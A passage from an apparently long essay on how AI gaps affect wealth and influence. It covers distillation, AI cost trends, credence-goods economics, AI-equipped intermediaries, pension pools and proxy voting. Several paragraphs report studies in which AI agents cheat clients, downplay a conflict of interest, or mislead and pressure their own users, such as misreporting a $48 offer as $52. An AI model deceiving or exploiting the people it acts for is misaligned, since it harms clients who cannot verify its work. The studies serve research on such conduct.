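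More recent games suggest that the difficulty persists in complicated situations. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the fate of one part of the board depended on the others in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This measure began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has stayed high. But humans still make more errors as fights accumulate towards the end of the middle game, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low throughout.

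Better teaching might help, although a rival has no reason to provide it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself the game, and showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four became better at solving such positions. But this was a very small sample, and grandmasters can absorb ideas that most people couldn't. AI models can now also explain their moves in English, as *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out, which may help weaker players learn this way too.

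### Copying the capability itself

Someone who can't copy what an AI does may still be able to get a similar AI. They can use an open-weight model without understanding it, just as the contest entrants could run code they hadn't written. The hotel family could download a model and give it their bookings, and it would adapt to their circumstances, though it would still lack the chain's records of past guests.

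Developers can also copy a model they can't download. In distillation, they send a strong model many questions and train another model on its answers. This is copying by watching, on a scale no person could manage. With enough examples, the new model can learn to answer questions nobody asked the original.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks in July. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official says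 Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

The dispute affects people outside both countries, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have all published open-weight models. If distillation explains much of their progress, stopping it would also delay capable AI for the small firms and poor states that rely on those models. Even if distillation is legal, that would not help these users if the leading developers stopped giving outsiders access to their best models, since there would be nothing to distil.

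Falling prices make capable AI available to more people without anyone having to permit it. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

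If the price of work at a given standard falls 13-fold a year, someone with a thirteenth of a rival's budget can afford the same amount of that work a year after the rival, and someone with a hundredth can afford it after about 21 months. By then, however, the rival can buy better work.

METR, which tests AI models, measures tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person. It reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of task models complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months, and has reached up to 27 hours for public models. Eight months is 2.2 doublings, so on this trend a model eight months behind the leader manages tasks of about six hours. If the trend and the eight-month gap both hold, the leader's tasks will stay nearly five times as long as the follower's.

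### What a delay costs

Suppose, for illustration, that wealth grows 20% a year for people with the newest AI and 10% for everyone else. If someone goes without the newest AI for *t* years, their wealth relative to people who had it throughout falls to (1.10/1.20)ᵗ of its starting level. After eight months (*t* = 2/3), that fraction is 0.94, a loss of about 6%. After ten years, it is 0.42, a loss of about 58%.

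A recurring delay falls between these cases. If an important new model comes out every year and the follower gets each one eight months late, the follower grows at 20% for only four months of every year.

| Time without the newest AI, over ten years | Relative position lost | What an initial 30% share becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Eight months, once | 6% | 28.8% |
| Eight months of every year | 44% | 19% |
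| All ten years | 58% | 15% |

If new models come out at least every eight months, a follower who is always eight months behind never has the newest one, so the last row applies. The losses are smaller when the growth rates are closer together. With growth rates of 10% and 7%, they are about 2%, 17% and 24%.

The formula assumes that latecomers find the same opportunities. In a race for a patent, a firm that is eight months late may lose the use of an invention for 20 years. The formula also assumes that the newest AI always makes its owner richer than an older one would, which isn't true of every task. A shopkeeper who wants correct accounts needs a model that can do them. Once she has one, her competitor's better model gives him no further advantage in bookkeeping, so her only loss is from the delay. But when she negotiates her lease, an old model may do worse as her landlord's model improves,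 so she can fall behind again with every new release.

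## Can people hire an AI-equipped intermediary whose work they cannot judge?

The shopkeeper with the outdated model could have her lease negotiated by an intermediary, someone who acts for a client and has AI the client lacks, in this case the newest model. She would avoid most of the obstacles to copying, since she would need neither her landlord's strategy nor his AI. But if the intermediary negotiates a rent of $3,000 a month, she can't tell whether a better one would have got $2,700, or whether the landlord made a lower offer she never heard about.

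The agent is selling her a credence good, a service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was needed or done well. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. For example, someone whose car runs again after an $800 repair does not know whether a $100 repair would have been enough. By contrast, shoppers can inspect clothes before buying them and judge a wine after drinking it.

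### Three ways to cheat a client

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) models such a market. Suppose a client has either a small problem or a large one, with equal probability, and can't tell which. A small treatment costs the expert $2 and fixes only a small problem. A large treatment costs the expert $6 and fixes either. Fixing the problem is worth $10 to the client.

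1. Each expert posts a price for each treatment, say $6 for the small one and $8 for the large one.
2. The client chooses an expert or goes home.
3. The expert finds out how large the problem is.
4. The expert provides one of the treatments and charges one of the prices.

| What happens | Client needs | Client gets | Client pays | Client's gain | Expert's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest small treatment | Small | Small | $6 | $4 | $4 |
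| Honest large treatment | Large | Large | $8 | $2 | $2 |
| Over-provision | Small | Large | $8 | $2 | $2 |
| Overcharging | Small | Small | $8 | $2 | $6 |
| Under-provision, at the higher price | Large | Small | $8 | −$8 | $6 |

The client can't tell an honest large treatment from over-provision or overcharging, because in each case the client pays $8 and has a working car. The client can detect only under-provision, since the car still won't start.

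An intermediary with AI has the same temptations. A law firm could bill for the best model and use a cheaper one, give a difficult case only a quick check, or sell a family with one savings account a complicated tax structure that it doesn't need.

### When competition makes experts honest

Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that competition makes experts treat clients correctly, at no extra cost, under three conditions. All clients must have the same chance of a large problem and value a solution equally. A client who accepts a diagnosis must also accept treatment from the same expert. Finally, either experts must be required to solve the problem (liability), or clients must be able to check which treatment they got (verifiability).

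With liability alone, experts charge the higher price for everything. Clients expect this, so they look for the expert whose higher price is lowest. Competition pushes that price down towards $4, the average cost of treating a client.

When treatment is verifiable, an expert's markups determine whether they have a reason to mislead clients. If a small treatment costs the expert $2 and a large one costs $6, then at prices of $6 and $8 the expert earns $4 on the small treatment and $2 on the large one, so they will always provide the small one. At prices of $6 and $10, the expert earns $4 either way and has no reason to mislead anyone. Clients who understand this avoid experts whose markups differ, and competition then pushes both prices towards cost.

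If clients differ, an expert with market power can profit by treating some of them badly. If clients can leave after a diagnosis, they may pay several experts to make the same one. Verifiability also requires clients to know what each treatment costs the expert, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit is a very strong assumption. It is even stronger for AI, because few clients will know how much an adviser's costs have changed. If costs fall 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, work that costs an adviser $13 this January may cost $1 next January.

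### What experts do in experiments

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested the theory on 936 students, who played 16 rounds with the values and costs in the example. Anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points on the same scale.

| Safeguard | Clients who traded, one seller each | Possible gains realised | Clients who traded, four competing sellers | Possible gains realised |
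|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 73% | 13% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 88% | 34% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | 99% | 92% |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicts, but verifiability alone had almost no effect. Sellers posted equal markups only about 4% of the time. Without any safeguard, 53% of clients with a large problem got the small treatment. Adding competition lowered prices and attracted more clients, but sellers then under-provided 73% of the time. When clients could also recognise sellers from earlier rounds, the market realised only 14% of the possible gains.

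Clients without safeguards or a choice of seller earned an average of 1.0 points a round, less than if they had hired no one. Of their sellers, 27% gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, even though cheating would have earned them more.

Cheating is also common outside the laboratory. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues sent passengers on taxi rides in Athens. Drivers took longer detours when passengers seemed not to know the route, and were about 15 percentage points more likely to manipulate the bill when passengers seemed not to know the tariff. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's family member to have one of seven major operations.

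Language models have so far made worse experts than people in these games. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) had human clients choose among experts run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he told to maximise the expert's earnings. Without safeguards, the model always provided the small treatment at the higher price. A group of four clients earned $3.58 in total with AI experts, compared with $7.40 with human experts, while the experts earned $5.19 instead of $3.20. An expert who cares only about money therefore has a reason to hand the work to an AI, even though the market as a whole does worse.

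In another of Erlei's experiments, human experts could choose what their AI would aim for. When clients couldn't see the choice, 53% of the experts picked an AI that served only the expert, partly because its prices were low. When clients could see it, only 11% of the experts picked that AI, and 58% picked one that maximised the combined earnings of expert and client. The market then realised 74% of the possible gains, compared with 52% when the choice was hidden. But Erlei guaranteed that the aims shown to clients were the real ones, and a real firm's client would need somebody to check this.

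Giving the client an AI as well is not enough. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used GPT-5.1 for both experts and clients. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and the AI clients began to trade, but they focused on low prices and ignored the markups. When the experts were self-interested and clients could recognise them, each group of four clients earned $55 in total, compared with the $102 it would have earned by refusing every offer. Telling the expert AI to maximise combined earnings nearly eliminated the fraud.

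### Financial advisers, human and artificial

Financial advice is the service most relevant to keeping a share of wealth. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors to financial advisers, posing as clients with various portfolios. Some portfolios reflected mistakes that are profitable for advisers, such as chasing recent winners, and the advisers often encouraged these mistakes. They also recommended actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had a diversified, cheap portfolio.

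According to ideas42's *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018), such conflicts of interest cost Americans $17 billion a year and lower an affected client's returns by an average of 1%. If a client earned 6% a year for 50 years while others earned 7%, the client would keep about 63% of their relative position. Someone who bought an index fund without advice would have done better.

About half the respondents in *AI Financial Advice* (2026) get financial advice from language models. The advice broadly matches what economists recommend over a lifetime, but it varies with the user's gender, financial knowledge and experience with AI, partly because people ask different questions. Models can also maintain their advice under pressure from clients. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), investors pressed seven models to approve a fraudulent investment, and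 the models reversed their warnings only 0.27% of the time.

These are general-purpose models, though, and an intermediary can give its model other priorities. In one trial in *Loyalty Capture* (2026), a model advising a company noted that profits were $30,000 short of the target for the chief executive's bonus, and that closing a research programme would save $75,000. The study finds that models can mention such a bonus yet treat it as a business reason rather than a conflict of interest. A client who reads the model's reasoning might see the bonus mentioned and find nothing wrong.

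A good result doesn't show that an agent was honest either. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations between AI agents, some of which could consult a simulated user. Agents with a user won 13.7% more on average, but in 14.3% of games they misled or pressured that user. One reported an offer of $52 when the other side had offered $48. Agents that misled or pressured their user got neither better nor worse deals than the rest, so a client couldn't have identified them from the price.

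### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows what can happen when people have agents of different quality. In December 2025, Anthropic set up a week-long marketplace for 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

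Four versions of the market ran in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest public model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants didn't know about this difference, or which version was real, until they had answered a survey. In the real version, every agent used Opus. From more than 500 listed items, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants then met to exchange the goods, which included snowboards and ping-pong balls.

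In the mixed markets, participants represented by Opus completed about two more deals than those represented by Haiku. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average, and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each difference was about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. A broken folding bicycle went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. A lab-grown ruby went for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Opus also seemed about seven percentage points more likely to find a buyer, but that could have been chance.

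Most participants didn't notice the difference between the agents. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. The survey showed them the results of all four markets side by side, which a real client would never see. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, that split could reflect chance or a moderate ability to recognise the better agent.

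Instructions about bargaining style mattered less than which model the agent used. Participants who asked their agents to bargain hard didn't sell more items or pay less. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also asked for higher prices in their interviews, and Anthropic found no significant effect after adjusting for this. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Still, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

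The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded household goods with colleagues, using money from their employer, and they had little reason to exploit each other. Anthropic also notes that the deals weren't random, so the price differences may be overstated if Opus found better opportunities. A market with professional sellers could produce larger or smaller gaps. Both models are now about a year old.

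*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated sales of consumer goods and found that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more. The household in the earlier example spends $60,000 a year and saves $3,000 of its wages. If it overpaid by 2% on everything, each receipt would look normal, but the household would lose about $1,200 a year, or 40% of those savings.

### How a fee can take the whole advantage

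Even an honest and skilful intermediary has to be paid. Suppose a client earns 5% a year investing alone, while AI-equipped investors earn 7%. The client hires a manager who also earns 7% and takes a fraction *f* of the client's assets as a fee each year. After *t* years, the client has (1 − *f*)ᵗ times as much as an investor who started with the same amount, earned 7% and paid no fee.

| Yearly fee | Client's return after the fee | Relative position kept after 50 years |
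|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.9% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 6.5% | 78% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 61% |
| 1.87% | 5% | 39% |

At a fee of 1.87%, the client does no better than without the manager, who produces a real gain of two percentage points and keeps all of it. If the manager reinvests the fees, that part of the client's share now belongs to someone who already had capable AI.

A manager without competitors could charge nearly this much, because any smaller fee still leaves the client better off. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, too, a single expert takes the whole gain, while competing experts leave it to the clients. In the laboratory markets with liability, competition raised clients' earnings from 2.1 to 4.6 points a round and cut sellers' from 3.4 to 1.2.

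But competition among managers may not protect clients if the managers all rent their AI from the same company. Even if managers underbid each other until they barely cover their costs, the company can raise the rent until clients are again left with 5%.

If the work has a fixed cost, small clients also pay a larger share of their assets. A charge of $500 a year is 0.05% of $1 million but 5% of $10,000. A client-owned organisation could divide the cost among its clients and would have less reason to overcharge them.

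### Why long-run influence is harder to buy than returns

Someone who hires a manager to beat the market this year will know by December whether the manager did. The client can offer a fifth of any gain above the market, which gives the manager a reason to try. But luck also affects the results, which makes the manager's skill hard to judge. If a manager's true advantage is 2 percentage points a year, and yearly results vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points, it takes about 100 years of results for the margin of error to shrink to the size of the advantage.

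A manager can also earn the bonus by taking risks that rarely cause losses. Suppose a fund sells insurance against a disaster that has a 2% chance each year and would wipe the fund out. The fund has a 67% chance of getting through 20 years without a loss, in which case the manager collects a bonus every year. Holding back the bonuses for several years makes this less attractive, but the delay would have to be very long to cover such a rare event.

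An effort to preserve long-run influence produces only one result, and it comes late. If a family hires an adviser to preserve its influence in 2080, by then the client may be dead and the firm closed, leaving nobody to collect damages or pay them. Nobody will know how much influence the family would have had with a different adviser. When the family is choosing an adviser, no earlier client can tell them how the adviser's work turned out.

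Reputation gives a selfish expert a reason to be honest only if the expert expects future business. Erlei and Meub explain that in a game with 16 rounds, such an expert has no reason to be honest in the last round. Clients expect this, so the expert gains nothing by being honest in the fifteenth, and the same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Real experts sometimes protect their reputations for longer than this argument predicts, but when a client buys a service only once, there is no later round to give the expert that incentive.

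The family could instead pay the adviser for something measurable along the way, such as wealth. The adviser might then exchange the family's voting shares for non-voting shares with a higher dividend. Every annual statement would look better, but the family would have less say in the companies it owns. Flexible influence is especially hard to specify in a contract because its value depends on uses the owner hasn't chosen yet.

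Clients can still buy the parts of the service they can check. They can insist on holding the shares in their own name with voting rights, paying a fee of 0.1%, and being able to leave at a month's notice. An index fund is easy to judge because anyone can compare its return with the index. A simple, low-fee service may preserve more influence for someone who can't evaluate a more ambitious strategy.

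### Second opinions, audits and legal duties

Competition may not reward honest advisers with more clients. Schoar, one of the researchers who audited financial advisers, testified to Congress that if many clients know little about finance, less scrupulous advisers can attract them with exaggerated claims, and honest ones find it hard to compete.

A second opinion could help clients see through such claims, and AI makes one cheap. In *Directional AI Advice*, an experiment with over 10,000 visits to a Chinese hospital, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offered randomly chosen patients a chatbot to use before they saw a doctor. Only 17% of them used it, but the offer still reduced the share of visits ending in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%.

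It is unclear whether the patients were better off, because the chatbot had its own bias. It almost always attached warnings to medicines but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time, which fits its developers' interest in avoiding lawsuits. Total spending didn't change. Doctors didn't change how they treated patients without access to the chatbot, so people who can't get a second opinion may not benefit from those who can. Two advisers who use the same model may also make the same mistake.

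Audits can uncover what no single client would notice, and AI advisers are easier to audit than human ones because an auditor can consult them hundreds of times while changing only one detail, which a team of actors could not do with a human adviser. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to advise 800 real households on how much to invest in stocks, changing only each household's stated tolerance for risk. The models relied on the stated tolerance about as heavily as when the researchers told them it was very reliable. Yet in a national American survey, 41% of households stated a different tolerance two years later.

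Clients can apply some of the lessons with little effort. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models that favoured sponsored products and found that a short request from the user stopped all of them from doing so, except when the products were harmful.

The law can also impose a fiduciary duty, which obliges an adviser to put the client's interests first. This is stricter than the standard ideas42 criticised in 2018, which required American brokers to give "suitable" advice, a word vague enough to let them recommend an expensive fund. But to enforce the duty, a client must prove that the adviser broke it, and Erlei and Meub note that fraud or negligence by experts is often impossible to prove. Courts could require intermediaries to keep their AI's instructions and records, so that an auditor with equally capable AI could examine them.

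People already trust doctors and pilots whose work they can't evaluate. Much of that trust rests on arrangements that don't depend on the client's judgement. Many countries separate doctors from pharmacies, so that a doctor earns nothing extra by prescribing more. Dulleck and colleagues cite research which found that when doctors in Japan sell the drugs they prescribe, profit margins influence what they prescribe. A similar rule could bar AI-equipped advisers from selling the investments they recommend.

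Airline passengers can rely on a safety record built from millions of flights and investigations of the crashes. Intermediaries who file tax returns or dispute insurance claims could build a similar record, since they handle thousands of cases and learn the results within months. An intermediary who promises influence in 2080 has no such record, because the results won't be known until then.

Pilots share their passengers' risk because they are on the same plane. A manager who has to keep most of their own savings in the client's fund similarly shares the client's returns, and so will avoid the hidden insurance risk. But if the manager and the client want different things from the companies they own, the manager would lose nothing by giving up the client's votes.

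## Can pension funds, cooperatives and mutuals hold capable AI for their members?

Clients who fear that an intermediary will exploit them can own the intermediary. Depositors own credit unions, policyholders own mutual insurers, and farmers own cooperatives that sell their crops. Pension funds take many legal forms, but most have no shareholders and exist to serve their members. Any of these organisations could offer pooled access, which means buying capable AI and directing it for many members.

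Suppose capable AI and staff competent to use it cost $5 million a year and add one percentage point to the return on members' savings. If each member has $50,000 in the pool, the extra return is $500 per member a year, so the pool needs 10,000 members to break even.

| Members | Cost per member | Yearly gain after the cost | Added to the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $5,000 | −$4,500 | −9 points |
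| 10,000 | $500 | $0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | $50 | $450 | 0.9 points |
| 1,000,000 | $5 | $495 | 0.99 points |

If AI-equipped rivals earn 7% a year and a member would earn 6% alone, the member earns 6.9% in the pool of 100,000. After 50 years, the member would keep 95% of their relative position in the pool, compared with 63% alone.

The pool needs $500 million in savings to break even, which takes 100,000 members if each has only $5,000. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI for a given standard of work falls 13-fold in a year. If $2 million of the pool's costs are for AI, that drop would let it break even with about 6,300 members who have $50,000 each. By then, though, rivals would have better models, and last year's standard of work may no longer add a full percentage point to returns.

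The extra point of return is the most doubtful assumption. By Sharpe's arithmetic, investors who beat the market do so at the expense of others. If pools own 10% of the market and beat it by one point, everyone else must trail it by an average of 0.11 points. If pools own half, the shortfall is one point, and if they own 90%, it is nine points. Few people would keep trading against them on those terms. So pools can't all beat the market by picking better stocks, though every pool can reduce what it spends on managing money.

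### Why large pension funds earn more

*Is Bigger Better?* (Dyck and Pomorski, 2011) looked for such economies of scale in 842 pension plans from several countries between 1990 and 2008. The largest plans earned 0.43 to 0.50 percentage points a year more than smaller ones, after costs and relative to benchmarks for the kinds of assets they owned. Dyck and Pomorski estimate that someone who saves the same amount every year for 40 years retires with 13% more in a plan with $33 billion than in one with $1 billion.

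Between a third and a half of the gain came from managing investments in-house. Outside managers who picked investments cost at least three times as much as a plan's own staff and earned about the same before costs. The largest fifth of plans ran 35.4% of their actively managed assets themselves, while the smallest fifth ran 2.7%, presumably because a small plan can't spread staff salaries over enough money. AI that did part of this work cheaply could let smaller plans stop paying outside managers.

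Most of the extra return came from private equity and real estate, where the largest plans beat the smallest by roughly 6 and 4 percentage points a year. *Scale Economies, Bargaining Power, and Investment Performance* (De Vries, Kalfa and colleagues, 2023) also finds that large plans negotiate lower fees and get into funds that perform better even before fees. Small plans could merge and bargain for lower fees too, but they couldn't all get into the best funds, which can take only a limited amount of money.

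Dyck and Pomorski's data come from plans that paid for a benchmarking service, and large plans are over-represented. They also note that the advantage of size is about as big as the gain other research attributes to passive investing in American stocks. A small plan that can't afford experts might therefore do nearly as well as a large one by buying an index fund. Mutual funds, by contrast, tend to do worse as they grow, partly because large trades move prices against the fund.

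### What AI has done for one very large pool

Norway's oil fund belongs to the state, but it shows what a wealthy fund can do with AI. Tangen (2026), who runs the fund, told the Norwegian parliament in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global* that all 680 employees use AI every day and more than half write code. He put the productivity gain at over 20%, based on employees' self-reports in an internal survey.

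Trading costs are easier to measure. They fell by 30% between 2023 and 2025, saving NOK 4.8 billion. Tangen credits several measures, including AI, which he considers significant, so this figure is an upper limit on what AI saved. The full saving is about 0.02% of the fund's NOK 21,000 billion.

In 2025 the fund's return was below its benchmark for the third year in a row, this time by 0.28 percentage points, or more than NOK 50 billion. Tangen mainly blames real estate, so these results are little evidence of the value of AI, though they do show that other decisions can easily outweigh it. Since it began, the fund has beaten its benchmark by 0.24 points. If the pool in the example gained only that much each year, it would need about 42,000 members to break even.

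CIO's *World's Largest Sovereign Wealth Fund Embeds AI Into Portfolio Management* quotes Norway's sovereign wealth fund as saying that its staff used AI to spot risky companies and sold them "before the broader market reacted". Judging the benefit would also require knowing how many of the companies the fund sold then did well. For now, staff mostly use AI to gather information, such as monitoring 7,000 companies for financial and ethical risks, and sometimes to rehearse a contract negotiation, according to Cyprus Mail's *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026). In Reuters' *Norway wealth fund moves towards some AI-driven decisions* (2026), officials said the fund plans to let AI make some investment decisions under human supervision, but not yet, because the tools still make errors.

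Norway's fund has gained much more by owning technology companies than it has saved by using their products. Over five years, it earned NOK 1,614 billion from the seven largest American technology companies, more than 300 times what it saved in trading costs. Anyone who held an index fund made a similar gain in proportion to their wealth. Owning these companies also exposes Norway's fund to losses if their shares fall, since its ten largest holdings now make up 21.3% of its stocks.

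### What owning the pool does for its members

Every firm deals with several groups, including investors, workers, suppliers and customers. The group that owns the firm controls it and receives its profits, while the others have to protect themselves by contract. In *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argues that ownership tends to go to whichever group makes the total cost lowest. That total includes what the other groups lose because contracts protect them badly, and what the owners lose by supervising managers, making decisions together and bearing risk.

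Customers gain the most from owning a company when they can't judge what it sells them. Someone who bought life insurance in the 1840s might pay premiums for decades before the family claimed anything. If investors owned the insurer, they could pay the reserves out to themselves in the meantime. In a mutual insurer, no separate group of owners profits from cheating the policyholders. This protects policyholders even if they never attend a meeting, because it depends on who receives the profits.

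AI-equipped advice is a credence good, so the same reasoning favours client ownership. Client ownership removes the organisation's motive for the over-provision and overcharging described in the previous section. Individual managers can still overpay themselves, hire friends, or buy an expensive AI system because it makes the fund look modern, and owning the fund doesn't make members any better at judging the system.

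They also have little reason to try. Suppose the managers of a pool with 100,000 members waste $10 million a year. A member who spends $20,000 on an investigation and stops the waste gets back only $100 a year, and the other members get the rest. Pension members often have even less reason to act, as Dyck and Pomorski point out. They can't move their money to a better plan, and it may be unclear whether they, their employer or taxpayers will have to cover a loss.

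Members of a pool can share the cost of supervision, as they do the cost of investing. If an independent auditor with AI as capable as the managers' costs $500,000 a year, each member of a 100,000-person pool pays $5. The members have to trust the auditor, but an auditor who only checks fees, trades and instructions to the AI controls none of their savings. Members should choose the auditor themselves, because managers have an interest in hiring a lenient one.

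Governance seems to affect returns. Dyck and Pomorski found what they call suggestive evidence that better-governed pension plans benefited more from being large. They had no direct measure of governance, so they assumed it was weaker in public plans than in corporate ones, and weakest in American public plans, where politics influences the choice of board members and limits salaries. A pool with similar pay limits might be able to buy capable AI but not hire anyone who can direct it.

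Ownership is also easier to exercise when members want the same thing, according to Hansmann. If a cooperative of 500 wheat farmers, each selling $400,000 of grain a year, spends $1 million on AI that raises the price by 1%, each farmer pays $2,000 and gains $4,000. The farmers all want a higher price for the same crop, and they can compare the cooperative's price with a private buyer's. Members of a pension fund all want good returns, but a 25-year-old can wait out a crash and a 64-year-old can't. If they also want the fund to protect their influence in 2080, they may disagree about what that influence should be used for.

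Christiano worries that institutions come to follow agendas of their own, and pooled funds could do the same. Managers of a bigger pool usually get more pay and prestige, so they may spend members' money on advertising and mergers. Pools that do this can outgrow those that only serve their members, and after some decades most pooled wealth could belong to organisations that are very good at growing. Their AI would do what the managers intend. Members' accounts could keep pace with the market even if the members' values had hardly any effect on how anyone used the money.

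### Who casts the votes?

A share of stock normally carries a vote on who sits on the company's board and on matters such as executive pay and mergers. When a fund owns the share, the fund's manager usually casts the vote. So members can keep their whole economic stake but have no say in the companies they partly own.

Some fund managers now give investors a say in how their funds vote. Investors in 32 Vanguard index funds can pick one of five voting policies, and each fund follows that policy when voting their proportional part of its shares. Vanguard (2026) reported in September that 507,000 investors had picked a policy, up from 82,000 in 2025. They own $151 billion of the roughly $4 trillion eligible, or less than 4%.

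| Policy | Share of participating money |
|---|---|
| Follow the company board's recommendations | 38% |
| Follow the fund's own policy | 28% |
| Follow a policy focused on investors' wealth, by the advisory firm Egan-Jones | 22% |
| Follow an environmental, social and governance policy, by the advisory firm Glass Lewis | 12% |
| Copy the proportions in which other shareholders vote | 1% |

The votes for two thirds of the participating money thus go to the board or back to the fund's manager. Investors have chosen the Egan-Jones and Glass Lewis policies for only about 1.3% of the eligible money. The choices also confirm that members of a pool want different things. Among investors who hold their funds directly at Vanguard, 38% of those under 30 chose the Glass Lewis policy, compared with 16% of those aged 62 to 80.

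Low participation may be partly due to inconvenience. In February, Vanguard (2026) counted about 22 million eligible investors, many of whom hold their funds through other firms. Those with an account at Vanguard can choose in its mobile app, and Vanguard (2025) expected more than 10% of them to take part. Vanguard plans to extend the programme to all its American stock index funds in 2027. Across the industry, more than 900 funds offered such a choice in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 the year before, according to *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026).

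Other fund managers may stop voting altogether. On 1 December 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, issued guidance that an adviser and a client can agree that the adviser won't vote, if the client gives informed consent. They can also agree on mirror voting, the last policy in the table. An adviser who does vote must still do so in the client's best interest, under the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*.

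The case for not voting shares is that it saves money and keeps fund managers from imposing their own opinions. Brian Daly, who heads the SEC division that oversees fund managers, made this case in a speech printed in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting* (2026). Daly argued that an index fund's job is to match an index, and that its managers should ask whether that job includes taking positions on how companies are run.

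However, people can lose influence when a fund that invests for them doesn't take a side in shareholder votes. Suppose an AI-equipped founder owns 40% of a company, index funds own 25%, and other investors own 35%. The founder wants to replace the board, and all the other shareholders are against it. If everyone votes, the founder loses by 60 to 40. If the index funds abstain or mirror the other votes, the founder wins with 53%. The founder alone then decides who runs the company, even though the funds' investors still own a quarter of it.

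### Ballots filled in by AI

People who hold shares directly can vote but often don't. Individuals vote about 30% of the time and institutions about 77%, according to *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026). If the other investors in the example are individuals and vote at the 30% rate, they cast only 10.5 of their 35 points. The founder then wins 40 to 35.5, even if every index fund votes against the founder.

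AI could make voting much less work. Daly imagines an agent that reads hundreds of companies' voting materials, compares them with an investor's stated values and recommends votes, almost free of charge. He added that people would have to train such agents and review their output. He was speaking to professional advisers, but an individual with 100 stocks could use one too. A cheap model that reads the documents correctly may be enough, because other people's better models don't make a ballot harder to fill in. But a rival with better AI may write proposals whose effects a cheap model misses.

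Large asset managers have already started using AI to help vote their clients' shares. JPMorgan's asset management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion, cut ties in January with the two main proxy advisers, Institutional Shareholder Services and Glass Lewis, which recommend votes to investors. It now relies on its own AI platform, Proxy IQ, according to Fortune (2026). Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026) write in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* that the platform would analyse data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and recommend votes to portfolio managers. The announcement doesn't show whether clients get better votes. AI now helps decide how their shares are voted, but JPMorgan decides what the AI should aim for.

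Companies are also automating shareholder votes in their own favour. SEC staff allowed Exxon Mobil in 2025, and Goldman Sachs and Tesla in September 2026, to let small shareholders sign up once to have their shares voted as the board recommends at every meeting. Any company may now copy Tesla's version. The activist investor James McRitchie called the scheme "blatantly one-sided" and wanted shareholders to be able to set standing instructions based on their own priorities, such as limits on executive pay.

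SEC staff replied in October that companies don't have to offer such alternatives. But a programme may let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations, under some conditions. A member-owned organisation could be that third party. With a million members, it could spend $5 million a year on AI and staff to study company ballots if each member paid $5. Members would keep their own shares and the organisation would never handle their savings, so its managers would have less opportunity to enrich themselves than those of a pension fund. However, companies decide whether to offer the option, and a board that expects to lose votes has no reason to offer it.

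### Giving small savers the returns of large ones

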